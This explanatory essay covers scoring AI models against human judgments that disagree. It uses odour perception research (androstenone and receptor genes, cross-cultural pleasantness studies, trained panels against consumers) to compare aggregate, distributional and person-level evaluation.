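# Evaluating AI models against human judgments that genuinely disagree

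## The problem of scoring a model when people disagree

Researchers evaluate many AI models by comparing their answers with human judgments. Several people, called raters, judge the same item, such as a sentence, a photograph or a smell. The researchers combine these judgments into a single answer, called the ground truth, and count how often the model's answer matches it. This method works well for questions such as how many dogs a photograph shows, where nearly everyone agrees and anyone who disagrees has usually miscounted. It works less well when competent people give different answers and repeat them when asked again.

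Androstenone, a steroid found in boar fat and human sweat, is a case of this kind. *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters odour perception* (Keller, Zhuang and colleagues, 2007) reports that some people find its smell offensive ("sweaty, urinous"), some find it pleasant ("sweet, floral") and some smell nothing. *Olfactory training in specific anosmia to androstenone* (Gillmeister, Nagai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 335 volunteers in Dresden, 103 of whom were classed as unable to smell it. The others rated its pleasantness at −0.9 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. The standard deviation was about 2, so a mildly favourable +1 and a disgusted −3 were each about one standard deviation from the average.

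If a model rates the pleasantness of androstenone at −0.9, the usual method gives it a perfect score. But nearly a third of the volunteers would not recognise the smell at all, and many of the others would say the rating was too high or too low. The average also depends on who is counted, and when the non-smellers are included, it is about −0.6 for all 335 volunteers.

### From several ratings to one answer key

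*Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) has 1,010 questions, and in 175 of them a language model has to pick the more pleasant of two molecules. The answer key comes from an earlier dataset in which people rated molecules from 0 to 100. Makri and colleagues took the mean rating for each molecule, paired molecules from above and below the median whose means were at least 10 points apart, and counted the one with the higher mean as correct. Given the molecules' names, the 21 model configurations scored between 70% and 75%, where guessing would give 50%. They call the benchmark's answers "objective ground-truth" but concede that the benchmark leaves out individual and cultural variation.

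The 75% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a person who sniffed both vials would prefer the one with the lower mean. If people do that for one pair in ten, the models are poor judges of smell by human standards, but if they do it for one pair in three, the models predict the average better than most people do. That rate can't be calculated from the means alone.

Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* examines GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that raters tagged with emotions. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" One chose excitement and joy, one approval and relief, one admiration, one gratitude, and one approval and desire. The dataset keeps any emotion that at least two raters picked, so the official answer is "approval", which three of the five did not choose. A language model trained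 on these consensus labels matched them better than 87% of the raters did. In Kucharski's view, such a model has learned, at best, the rule for combining the raters' answers.

The consensus label doesn't record that the raters split five ways, or that one of them read the comment as gratitude. Losing that information can change which model looks best. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models on 300 TikTok posts from around a state election in Saxony. Raters mostly agreed on whether a post concerned Saxony, and on this question the largest Qwen model far outdid a mid-sized one (0.84 against 0.40 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1). The mid-sized model came closer to the raters' actual split on whether a post was intolerant, which divided them, with a squared error of 0.12 against 0.20. The two questions also differ in other ways, so this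 is only suggestive. Still, a benchmark made up of agreed answers would have shown only the large model's lead.

### Four reasons why ratings differ

How much the loss matters depends on why the raters gave different answers. Sometimes one of them made a mistake. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters judged 500 pairs of sentences for whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (a task called natural language inference), and briefly explained each label. In one pair, the first sentence said there was little effort to convert people in Asia "despite the Jesuit presence", and the second said the Jesuit presence had helped to convert them. All four raters marked a contradiction. One of them also marked that the second sentence followed from the first, with an explanation about a speaker who does not understand, which fits neither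 sentence. At least a month later, the raters reviewed all the labels without names attached, and all four, including the one who had given that label, rejected it.

Smell researchers screen for careless raters too. In *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules*, Keller and Vosshall (2016) had 61 people rate 1,000 samples over ten visits, then dropped the six with the lowest olfactory performance as "possible malingerers" or people with a weak sense of smell. This rule is blunt because it removes about a tenth of any group, however diligent, and can exclude careful raters who have a weak sense of smell.

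A second possibility is that the item itself is ambiguous, so that a single attentive rater could judge it either way. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which "that can talk" could grammatically describe the bird or the cage. Smells can be ambiguous in much the same way. Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e* describes an experiment in which people smelled the same odorants a week apart under different names. They judged a mixture of isovaleric and butyric acid very differently when it was called "Parmesan cheese" than when it was called "vomit". *Odor quality profile is partially influenced by verbal cues* reports that people also describe isovaleric acid alone differently depending on which of the two words they see. For a range of odours, *Verbally Induced Olfactory Illusions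 Are Not Caused by Visual Processing* reports average pleasantness of 5.96 under a positive name, 5.25 under a neutral one and 4.53 under a negative one. In most rating studies the vial has no name on it, so each rater has to supply one, and two raters may disagree just because they thought of different names.

Rater noise is the variation in one person's answers to the same item on different occasions, and it is common in text labelling. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, had 16 crowdworkers label the same 200 texts twice, two weeks apart, in four different tasks. They gave the same answer 74% of the time, and the most consistent worker did so 81.5% of the time. Earlier raters had disagreed about these texts, so consistency is probably higher on ordinary ones. It isn't clear that expertise solves the problem. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do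 Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function in the story, repeating the whole task three times, weeks or months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but labelled the segments differently. Agreement on the labels was between 0.17 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures come from only one person, though that person had invented the labels.

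A person's rating of a smell can change for bodily reasons. Gillmeister and colleagues cite earlier work in which women tended to find androstenone more pleasant around ovulation than at other times. Keller and Vosshall presented 20 of their molecules twice, and the average ratings mostly stayed the same. At high concentration, though, three of the molecules got clearly different average ratings the second time, and Keller and Vosshall say they do not understand why. Since the average for the whole group changed, a change in the vials would explain this at least as well as a change in the people.

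The remaining source, and the main subject here, is stable disagreement, meaning differences between raters about particular items that persist when the raters judge again. The androstenone volunteers seem to be an example, for reasons given in the next part. For text, Chew and colleagues give an invented example in which two raters judge the remark "You're being ridiculous" twice. One marks it offensive both times, the other marks it inoffensive both times, and each stands by the answer afterwards. Real data also suggest stable disagreement. Raters in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) could choose several labels at once, but in 83% of responses they chose only one. The paper concludes that much of the variation lies between people and that individuals are mostly not undecided. This doesn't quite prove that the disagreement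 is stable, because a person can be sure of one answer today and equally sure of another next month. *Who and What?* (2026) adds that individual reactions to certain items may explain more of the variation than the raters' characteristics or the items do on their own.

Chew and colleagues put these sources into one model. The label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* depends on

μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, βⱼ, ρᵢ and σᵢⱼₜ.

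Here μⱼ is the interpretation of the item that people share, and δᵢⱼ is this rater's own lasting departure from it, so their sum is the answer the rater believes is right. The term βⱼ is the item's ambiguity. The term σᵢⱼₜ covers anything specific to the occasion, such as fatigue or a misclick, so careless errors and wavering look alike in the data unless someone asks the rater to check. The term ρᵢ covers a rater's general habits, which were strong among Keller and Vosshall's raters. One of them applied the word "fish" to 505 of the 1,000 samples, and three never used it. Such a habit is stable, but it reveals little about how any particular sample smells to that person, so it does not count as stable disagreement in the sense used here.

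Averaging over enough raters tends to cancel out slips and momentary wavering, as long as these don't all lean the same way. But it misrepresents stable disagreement, because if half a group rates an item −3 and the other half rates it +3, the average is zero, which describes nobody's view.

Unfortunately, ratings do not come labelled with the reason raters disagree. Another of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' pairs says that a newspaper price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and then that it can be as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction and later retracted the label as an error, but two of the other three raters thought it made sense. Abercrombie and colleagues tried to sort items by comparing how far raters agreed with one another and how far they agreed with their own earlier ratings. They expected both kinds of agreement to be low on ambiguous items, but only agreement between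 raters to be low on subjective ones. When two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their labels were not significantly related to the agreement scores. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other, so the test may have failed because their labels were unreliable.

### Why smell and taste make a good test case

A researcher can dilute androstenone to a known strength and have the same person smell it again a month later. Researchers can also repeat a sentence, but a reader who remembers it may just repeat the earlier answer. An unfamiliar odour among several hundred is probably harder to remember.

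Some differences between people's judgments also have a known genetic cause. Keller and colleagues tested 337 human odorant receptors in cultured cells and found one, OR7D4, that responded strongly to androstenone. A common variant of its gene produces a receptor that barely works. People with one copy of that variant rated androstenone as weaker and more pleasant than people with two working copies did, and they were less likely to call it "sickening" and more likely to say that it smelled of vanilla. Of the 66 odours in the study, only androstenone and a close chemical relative differed in perceived strength between the two groups. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* lists similar findings for other receptors, including one for isovaleric acid, the "cheese or vomit" odorant. *Genetic Variation of an Odorant Receptor OR7D4 and Sensory Perception* (Lunde, Egelandsdal and colleagues,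 2012) found that people with two working copies of the gene liked cooked pork containing androstenone less than other people did. Differences in how people perceive bitter taste also come partly from receptor genes.

So when one person says urine and another says vanilla, there is sometimes independent evidence that neither is being careless. But some people with two weak copies of OR7D4 can smell androstenone, and some with two working copies cannot. *From musk to body odor* finds that the common variant accounts for just 2.5% of the variation in how strong people judge androstenone to be. In Dresden the gene was related to how pleasant people found the smell, but not to whether they could smell it. A "stable" inability to smell androstenone is also not always permanent. Gillmeister and colleagues had 68 of the non-smellers sniff it twice a day for about two months, and by the end 49 could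 detect it.

No laboratory has an instrument that can measure the correct pleasantness of a smell. Kucharski recalls Francis Galton's account of a livestock show where a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds, which anyone could check on the scales. Chemical analysis can identify what is in a vial, but *Olfactory Perception in Relation to the Physicochemical Odor Space* points out that pleasantness also depends on context and experience, so molecular structure cannot completely determine it. Researchers can control what people smell, but they need people to judge how pleasant it is.

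### Four ways to score a model

Aggregate scoring is the usual method. The model gives one answer per item, and the researcher compares it with one value, such as the mean rating or the majority vote.

In distributional scoring, the model predicts how people's answers are distributed, and the researcher compares the prediction with their actual answers. A good prediction for androstenone would be that about 31% of the Dresden volunteers smell nothing and that the others' ratings vary widely around a slightly negative average.

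Person-level scoring, often called perspectivist evaluation, tests whether the model can predict what a particular rater or group will say. For example, the model might get a volunteer's ratings of fifty odours and have to predict the same volunteer's rating of another odour, androstenone.

Pluralistic evaluation is for behaviour that can't be reduced to a rating. For example, people perceive the smell of androstenone differently, so a chatbot asked what it smells like can describe the range of experiences, adapt its answer to what the user has already mentioned, or give each description about as often as people do.

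### How disagreement became information

For a long time, the standard response to disagreement was to try to work out the correct answer. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for this that is still widely used. It starts with an initial guess at the correct labels, estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. This improves on counting votes because reliable raters get more influence than unreliable ones. But the method assumes that every item has one correct label, so if it is applied to judgments of how androstenone smells, it may rate the people who smell vanilla as unreliable.

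Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, trace the change of view in language research to Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2015 that disagreement can reflect real differences in how people interpret the same text. Others had noticed this before them, and in the following years researchers began to publish datasets that kept every rater's answers. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the phenomenon its lasting name, "human label variation". Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right, and distinguishes variation from errors such as lapses of attention. Plank also found that many of the researchers who had devised ways to train models on varied labels were still testing those models against a single correct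 label.

Since then, some researchers have returned to studying errors, arguing that some unusual labels are mistakes rather than different perspectives. Weber-Genzel and colleagues let their raters withdraw labels and found at least one mistake in 188 of the 500 items. The items still had 1.5 different labels on average after the withdrawals. Some raters may have withdrawn labels because they changed their minds, since they had by then read one another's explanations. Such checks remain rare. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves.

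## How much people differ in what they smell and taste

Androstenone is an extreme case, which is partly why researchers study it. To find out how much people disagree about smells in general, they need to test several odours on people who grew up with different foods, climates and habits.

### Ten odours in nine cultures

Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, asked 225 people from nine non-Western cultures to rank ten odorants from most to least pleasant. Two groups lived in cities, in Mexico and Thailand. The other seven were small-scale societies, such as the Maniq, who hunt and gather in the rainforest of southern Thailand, and the Chachi, who farm and fish along a river in Ecuador. Each odorant was a single kind of molecule in a device like a felt-tip pen. People smelled all ten pens in a random order and then lined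 them up by preference, smelling any of them again if they wanted to. Arshamian and colleagues used ranks because rating scales are unfamiliar in some of these communities.

Their analysis splits each rank into parts. If person *i* from culture *k* ranks odorant *j*, then

rank = 5.5 + aⱼ + bⱼₖ + eᵢⱼ.

The 5.5 is the average of the ranks from 1 to 10. The term aⱼ is how far people in general place the odorant from that average, bⱼₖ is the further shift shared by members of one culture, and eᵢⱼ is the individual's remaining shift. The equation has no term for how much a culture likes smells overall. Everyone must assign the same ten ranks, so the ranks can't distinguish a group that enjoys nearly every odour from one that enjoys hardly any.

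Differences between the odorants, the part on which raters agree, explained 41% of the variation in the ranks. Cultural shifts explained 6%, and the remaining 54% was individual (the total is 101% because of rounding). Converted to places in the ranking, these percentages mean that a culture's average rank for an odorant typically lay about 0.7 of a place from the overall average, and a person's own rank lay about 2.1 places from their culture's average.

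Arshamian and colleagues define the 54% in their results as a mixture of individual preference and noise from perception or from the task, although the paper's summary describes it as personal taste. Separating stable disagreement from rater noise requires knowing how consistent each person is, which a single ranking per person does not show.

Because culture explained only 6% of the variation, Arshamian and colleagues checked that their method could detect a strong cultural effect. They shuffled the odorant labels in the data, using the same shuffle for everyone within a culture and a different one for each culture. This simulates cultures that each have their own preferences, shared by their members. Culture then explained 41% of the variation. They also shuffled people between cultures at random, which should remove any real effect, and culture still explained 2%. The true contribution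 of culture is therefore probably closer to 4% than to 6%. Grouping the cultures by continent or by how they get their food explained even less. For comparison, they cite an estimate that culture may account for up to half of the variation in how attractive people find faces.

They also compared the participants two at a time using Kendall's tau, which is the share of odorant pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.32 for two people from the same culture, which means they agreed about which of two odorants was more pleasant 66% of the time. For two people from different cultures, the average was 0.28, or 64% agreement. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

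The averages for whole cultures agreed much better, with a mean correlation of 0.82. This is expected, because averaging over 25 people cuts the individual part of the variation to a twenty-fifth, from 54% to about 2%, but leaves the 41% that everyone shares unchanged. Two groups can therefore have very similar averages even if any two of their members often disagree.

Arshamian and colleagues also trained a model on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules and had it predict people's rankings of the ten odorants from the odorants' chemical structures. Its predictions matched people's rankings better than the rankings of other members of their own culture did. That is a real achievement for a model that had no data from these communities. But outperforming another member of the same culture is a fairly low bar, because one person's ranking reflects their quirks and mistakes, while a prediction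 based on many people's ratings mostly doesn't.

The 41% also depends on the choice of odorants. Arshamian and colleagues picked ten whose average ratings from New Yorkers differed widely, from isovaleric acid, the "cheese or vomit" molecule, to vanillin. These averages varied more than those of 99.8% of random sets of ten from the same collection. People can agree more easily on whether vanilla smells better than vomit than on which of two flowers smells better, so ten odours of similar pleasantness would probably have produced a smaller shared part and a larger individual one.

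Field conditions may also have added to the individual part. The Maniq agreed least with one another and with everyone else. The researchers suspected that humid weather had affected some of the odorants at that site, but they couldn't measure this at the time.

### Why ranks can agree when ratings differ

Suppose one group rates four odours 80, 60, 40 and 20 out of 100, and another rates them 90, 80, 70 and 60. The rank orders are identical, but the second group likes all four and the first group likes only two. A study that collects only ranks would find no difference between the groups.

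In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (2026), Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues asked 394 people, more than half of them children, to rate 11 odours, most of them from food. The participants were Hadza from Tanzania, some of whom still hunt and gather; Dani, who farm in the highlands of Papua; Pakistanis from around Lahore; and Scots from Stirling. The average rank correlation between two cultures was 0.79, close to what Arshamian and colleagues found for their group averages, and all four groups rated fish lowest. But the Hadza gave fish an average of 48.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the Pakistanis gave it 13.95.

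The Hadza were divided over the smell, though Kowal and colleagues describe their rating as less negative and closer to the midpoint. The Hadza answered on a three-point scale ("I don't like it", "not sure", "I like it"), which the researchers converted to 0, 50 and 100. The mean was 48.5 and the standard deviation was 47.91, close to the largest possible. With that mean and spread, fewer than one person in ten can have answered "not sure", the answer closest to the mean, and the rest must have split almost evenly between liking the smell and disliking it.

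The other three groups used a five-point scale, which makes the comparison less reliable. A Scot who mildly liked a smell could choose "I like it" and score 75 instead of choosing "I really like it" and scoring 100, but a Hadza participant with the same opinion would score 100. The Hadza's shorter scale pushes mild opinions to the ends, so it could account for some of the wide spread in their answers and some of their unusually high ratings overall.

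The scale can't explain everything, though. The amount of agreement within a culture differed between cultures for seven of the 11 odours. For butter, the Pakistanis agreed with one another most, and two of the groups that agreed less had used the same five-point scale as they had. Kowal and colleagues suggest that Pakistanis agree about butter because they regularly eat butter and ghee, and that the Hadza disagree about fish because some of them live nearer a lake. The researchers did not record what people ate, and they call both explanations speculative.

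In *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals*, Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025) asked people in 16 mostly urban regions, from Argentina to Japan, to rate eight odorants on 12 scales, including how pleasant, intense, edible, bitter and medicinal each one smelled. The region where people lived explained 9.6% of the variation in a summary of these ratings, while age explained 1.1% and gender 0.3%. Region explained more of the variation in intensity ratings (17%) than in pleasantness ratings (8%).

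The 8% for pleasantness looks like a replication of the 6% from the ranking study, but the two figures measure nearly opposite things. Drnovsek and colleagues gave each person one score per scale:

score = average over the eight odours of (the person's rating − everyone's average rating).

If someone rates every odour 15 points more intense than other people do, their intensity score is +15. If someone else rates banana 40 points more pleasant than average, cloves 40 points less pleasant, and the other six odours as average, the differences cancel and their pleasantness score is zero, the same as for a completely typical rater. The score therefore captures a person's general tendency to rate high or low, but not their disagreements about particular smells. Ranks preserve those disagreements but remove the general tendency.

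People who generally give high ratings for intensity may have a sensitive nose, but they may also habitually mark the right-hand end of the line, or "intense" may have been translated into a word that sounds weaker in their language. Drnovsek and colleagues used a common training course and identical pens, and checked the translations by translating them back. But these precautions can't establish whether two people who both mark 70 are having the same experience, and the 17% for intensity may partly reflect how people in different places use the scale.

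They also calculated a second measure, which deals with part of this problem by comparing how different each pair of odours seems to a person across all 12 scales. Adding 15 points to all of someone's intensity ratings doesn't change these differences, so a habit of rating everything high doesn't affect the measure. Region still explained 8.2% of the variation, so some regional differences go beyond a general shift in ratings. However, a person who uses the whole line will still appear to find every pair of odours more different than a person who stays near the middle.

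Together, the three studies support the claim that individuals differ greatly, and cultures only modestly, in how they rank odours by pleasantness. Knowing where people come from therefore does little to predict which of two smells they will prefer. Cultures differ more on some other measures, such as intensity, absolute liking and how much group members agree with one another. It is still unclear how much of that is due to smell and how much to rating habits.

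### From a gene to a rating

People differ partly because they have different receptors. Humans have about 400 working genes for odorant receptors, and *From musk to body odor* estimates that about 30% of the copies differ in function between any two people. *Is It Possible to Predict the Odor of a Molecule* calls the inability to smell one particular substance "more the rule than the exception".

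OR7D4, the androstenone receptor, shows how a gene can affect a rating through several steps. The common weak variant changes two of the receptor's amino acids, so the receptor barely responds and the nose presumably sends a weaker signal. This would explain why people with the variant tend to find androstenone less intense. It would also explain why they find it more pleasant, if the full-strength smell is unpleasant. Herz (2025) notes in *Smell Is Emotion* that typical bad smells get steadily worse as they get stronger, while typical good ones improve up to a point and then become too strong.

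Guaiacol, which smells of smoke, follows the same pattern. According to *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do*, variation in the receptor OR10G4 explained 15% of the differences in how intense people found guaiacol and just over 10% of the differences in how pleasant they found it. Vanillin also activates this receptor, but only weakly, and variation in the receptor had no detectable effect on people's ratings of it. A defective receptor probably matters less when an odorant mainly activates other receptors.

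*From musk to body odor* offers further evidence that genes affect pleasantness through intensity. Its researchers tested 1,000 Han Chinese participants and a smaller group in New York, and every variant that was significantly related to how pleasant an odour seemed was also related to how strong it seemed. Gillmeister and colleagues' results from Dresden fit this less well. Among people who could smell androstenone, those with two working copies of OR7D4 rated its pleasantness −1.37 on average, on the scale from −5 to +5, while those with at least one weak copy rated it 0.18. The two groups did not differ significantly in how intense they found the smell, but only 11 people had a weak copy, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

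One result was the opposite of what tests in cultured cells would predict. The molecule 3M2H, which gives underarm sweat much of its characteristic smell, activates the usual version of a receptor called OR51B2 in these cells. A variant of the receptor did not respond at all, yet people with two copies of that variant rated 3M2H as stronger than other people did. The researchers suspect that cultured cells don't fully reproduce conditions in the nose.

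Estimates of how much a single gene matters vary widely. In the study that first connected OR7D4 with androstenone, Keller and colleagues found that the gene explained almost 40% of the variation in how intense the smell seemed at high concentration. In its announcement, *Gene determines whether male body odor smells pleasant*, Rockefeller University said that the variants accounted for "a large part" of the differences between people. *From musk to body odor* later reported much lower figures for androstenone and higher ones for some other odours.

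| Odorant | Receptor gene | Variation in intensity explained, Han Chinese group | Variation in intensity explained, New York group |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-ionone (violets) | OR5A1 | 21.6% | 31.9% |
| Galaxolide (a synthetic musk) | OR4D6 | 13.3% | 7.5% |
| 3M2H (underarm sweat) | OR51B2 | 4.1% | 10.0% |
| Androstenone | OR7D4 | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The two androstenone figures come from different variants of OR7D4. In New York, the common weak variant was not significantly related to intensity, though it was related to pleasantness. Differences in concentration and method might explain part of the gap between 40% and 2.5%. First estimates of genetic effects also tend to be too high, because striking results are more likely to be noticed.

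A gene that explains only a small percentage of the variation can still have a sizable effect on the people who carry the variant. In the Han Chinese group, having two weak copies lowered the intensity ranking by about a fifth of the scale for both androstenone and β-ionone. But in East Asia about 22% of copies of OR7D4 are the weak version, so only about 5% of people have two of them. For the β-ionone gene the share is 76%, and about 58% of people have two weak copies. A variant that divides the population nearly in half explains far more of the overall variation than one that affects a small minority, even if the effect on the people affected is the same size.

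These differences are also specific to particular smells. The genes that affect how strongly people smell β-ionone (violets) and Galaxolide (musk) lie close together on the same chromosome, and people often inherit their variants together. Even so, how strongly people smelled one was uncorrelated with how strongly they smelled the other (the correlation was −0.01). A model therefore couldn't predict someone's response to musk by assuming that a weak response to violets means a poor sense of smell overall.

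All these experiments used single molecules. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* cautions that such strong effects of one gene are probably exceptions, because most everyday scents contain dozens of molecules and each molecule usually activates several receptors. If one receptor works badly, the others can often make up for it. Even for single molecules, receptor genes leave most of the variation unexplained. *Variation in olfactory neuron repertoires is genetically controlled and environmentally modulated* points to another possible source, the number of nerve cells with each type of receptor. This number varies between strains of mice, and those with more cells of a given type are more sensitive to the matching odour. Nobody yet knows whether human noses vary as much.

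A single gene can have a much larger effect in taste. TAS2R38 codes for a receptor on the tongue that responds to PTC, a chemical that some people find intensely bitter and others can barely taste. In 2003 Kim and colleagues reported that differences in this gene account for 55% to 85% of the variation in sensitivity to PTC. The tongue has only about 25 kinds of bitter receptor, and tasting PTC depends mainly on this one, so the others do little to compensate in people with the insensitive version. The result applies to PTC and a few related chemicals, so it doesn't mean that one gene determines how bitter people find coffee or beer.

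Coriander is often described as a similar case, because some people say the leaves taste of soap. Herz attributes this to a non-working gene that leaves people able to smell the soapy part of the aroma but not the herbal part. The measured genetic effect is much weaker than that explanation suggests. In 2012 Eriksson and colleagues compared the genes of 14,604 customers of the testing company 23andMe with their answers about whether coriander tasted soapy. The best predictor was a variant among a group of smell receptor genes, so the soapy "taste" is probably largely a smell. Each copy of the protective version reduced the odds of tasting soap by only about 19%, and all the common variants together accounted for about 9% of the variation.

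### Learning, familiarity and words

Two people with identical receptors can still disagree about a smell because they first smelled it in different places. Herz gives the example of methyl salicylate, or wintergreen. In Britain it is common in toilet cleaners and ointments, and people rate it as very unpleasant. In the United States it flavours sweets and chewing gum, and people rate it highly. This cultural difference is large, but it concerns one odour whose uses differ between two countries. The average effect of culture could still be small across ten odours not chosen for that reason.

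Herz argues that people learn most of their likes and dislikes in smell, but concedes that innate influences are difficult to rule out. Arshamian and colleagues say the agreement they found doesn't settle whether such preferences are learned or innate, since people everywhere encounter rotting meat and ripe fruit and could learn the same preferences from them.

Kowal and colleagues included children because they expected culture to have influenced adults more, since adults have had longer to absorb it. If so, adults' ratings should vary more than children's, but the amount of variation was about the same in all four age groups. The only difference appeared when the children were divided more finely by age, with three- and four-year-olds varying more than those aged nine to ten or 13 to 15. This could mean that children gradually come to share older people's preferences, but it could equally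 mean that three-year-olds are inconsistent when they give ratings by pointing at smiley faces.

Familiarity predicted pleasantness better than age did. People in all four cultures tended to prefer the smells they said they knew, and familiarity explained 13.5% of the variation in pleasantness. Repeated exposure may make people like a smell more, but people may also seek out foods they enjoy and so come to know their smells. The study didn't check whether people who said they knew a smell could identify it.

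Language also causes differences, and it can affect what people say about an odour without affecting how much they like it. English speakers usually describe a smell by naming something that has it, such as lemon or smoke. The Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people of the Malay Peninsula, have about a dozen words for smells themselves, including one for a bloody smell that attracts tigers. In 2014 the linguists Asifa Majid and Niclas Burenhult asked Jahai and English speakers to name colours and smells. The Jahai agreed with one another about as much on smells as on colours. The English speakers agreed on the colours, but they gave long descriptions of the smells that differed from person to person. In an AI benchmark, the English speakers' answers would have looked like deep disagreement about the odours, though much of it may have come from a lack of shared words.

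In 2018 Majid and colleagues compared 30 Jahai speakers with 30 Dutch speakers and filmed their faces as they smelled single molecules. The Dutch speakers mostly named sources and the Jahai speakers mostly used their abstract smell words, but the two groups' first facial reactions were the same. Asking both groups how "musty" each odour was could therefore reveal a cultural difference that asking how much they liked it would not.

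## Deciding what the model should be scored against

A researcher has to settle the question before collecting any ratings, because it can affect whether raters disagree, as it did with the Jahai and Dutch speakers. Lawless and Heymann's textbook *Sensory Evaluation of Food* treats matching a test's method to its purpose as the central principle of its field. The same principle applies to AI models. The target, which is whatever a researcher compares the model's answers with, depends on how someone plans to use those answers.

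### What a perfume company might ask

Suppose a perfume company is thinking of using β-ionone, the violet-scented molecule, and wants an AI model's help.

The company's chemists may ask whether β-ionone activates the receptor OR5A1. A model's answer can be scored against a laboratory measurement, in which technicians put the receptor into cultured cells, add the odorant at several concentrations and record the response. The question has to specify which version of the receptor, since people carry different ones, but no one has to smell the odorant.

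Ratings are a poor substitute for that measurement. In *More than meets the AI*, Barwich and Lloyd (2022) distinguish the chemical features that predict how people describe a smell from the features the receptors detect, which smell researchers often treat as the same. Sulphur in a molecule could predict the word "garlic" even if the receptors respond to some other feature that sulphur compounds share. They object to the view, which they found among several leading researchers, that a model can safely ignore the receptors. Their objection matters if the company wants to know why a molecule smells of violets, or to design one unlike anything in the model's training data. If it only needs a description of a fairly ordinary molecule, a model that ignores receptors may do well enough.

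A perfumer may ask how a trained panel would describe β-ionone. The model should then be scored against the panel's average score for each word on a fixed list, such as "floral" or "woody". The perfumer wants one consistent description to compare with next year's batch, so differences between panel members are mostly a nuisance.

The marketing department wants to know what share of buyers would like the scent, so its target is the distribution of ratings among likely buyers. The average rating can mislead here. Suppose every buyer gives perfume A 6 out of 9, while half give perfume B 9 and the other half give it 2. Perfume A has the higher average (6 against 5.5), but half the buyers love perfume B. Such a split is plausible for β-ionone. In 2013 Jaeger and colleagues found that people with the sensitive version of the gene OR5A1 typically called foods and products containing β-ionone "fragrant"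 and "floral", that less sensitive people described them differently, and that the gene helped to explain which products people chose.

Finally, an online shop may ask whether a particular customer would like the perfume. Only that customer's reaction can answer that. A model that answers "floral, and most people like it" may be right about both the panel and the market, and still recommend the perfume to someone who can barely smell it.

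### Trained panels describe, consumers say what they like

Sensory scientists, who test foods and scents for industry, ask one group of people to describe a product and another how much they like it. The descriptive panel usually has about eight to twelve members, screened for how well they detect and tell apart the relevant smells. The members agree on a list of words and a physical sample to represent each one, practise until they use the scale in similar ways, and then rate the products separately, usually more than once. To measure liking, researchers recruit a hundred or more ordinary users of the product, give them no training, and ask for a rating, often on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely".

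Lawless and Heymann advise against asking a trained panel what it likes. Training teaches panelists to break a smell into its parts, while shoppers react to the whole. The panel is also too small. If six of its twelve members like a scent, the share of buyers who like it could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, even if the panel were a random sample of buyers. It isn't a random sample, because its members are screened.

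Wine offers some evidence that experts like different things from other people. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (2008), Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 blind tastings. On average, people enjoyed the more expensive wines slightly less. People with wine training didn't show this pattern, and may have enjoyed the more expensive wines more. A model scored against trained tasters' enjoyment would therefore be a doubtful guide to what most customers enjoy, though the study doesn't show whether training changed people's tastes or attracted people whose tastes already differed.

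A different problem with asking untrained people for descriptions is that they may understand the words differently. *Accurate prediction of personalized olfactory perception from large-scale chemoinformatic features* (Li, Panwar and colleagues, 2017) examined ratings by 49 untrained people. For the sulphur compound cyclopentanethiol, 16 did not use the word "garlic", while nine gave it 100 out of 100. About half rated 2-acetylpyridine 0 for "warm", and the rest found some warmth in it. Li and colleagues suspect that "warm" is an ambiguous word for a smell. A panel that had first agreed on a sample of "warm" would probably have disagreed less.

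Averages over many people can still be reliable. The chemist Andrew Dravnieks had 140 people rate 159 odorants against 146 descriptions, including "wet dog" and "burnt rubber", and *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* reports that the average profiles were similar across different sets of raters. In a 2017 review, Ares and Varela argued that untrained consumers can often describe products well enough to replace a trained panel. The rule against asking consumers to describe products is therefore weaker than the rule against asking trained panels what they like. Using more raters can make up for their lack of training, but a dozen specialists won't be representative of buyers however much training they have.

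Agreement within a trained panel is also weak evidence that the public would agree, because the panel leader has worked to produce that agreement. Practice removes differences in how people use words, as intended, but screening can also remove differences in what they smell. A panel leader who rejects applicants with a weak response to β-ionone will get a clear and repeatable description of violets. In East Asia, where most people have two weak copies of the gene, much of the public may not recognise that description. *Data based predictive models for odor perception* notes that some smell models learn from untrained people and others from experts, which makes the models hard to compare. Two such models with equal scores would have succeeded at different tasks.

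### Can a judgment of taste be correct?

A trained panel's average is a reasonable answer key for descriptions of how something smells, but it is less clear that a judgment like "β-ionone smells pleasant" can have an answer key. Philosophers have argued about such judgments for centuries.

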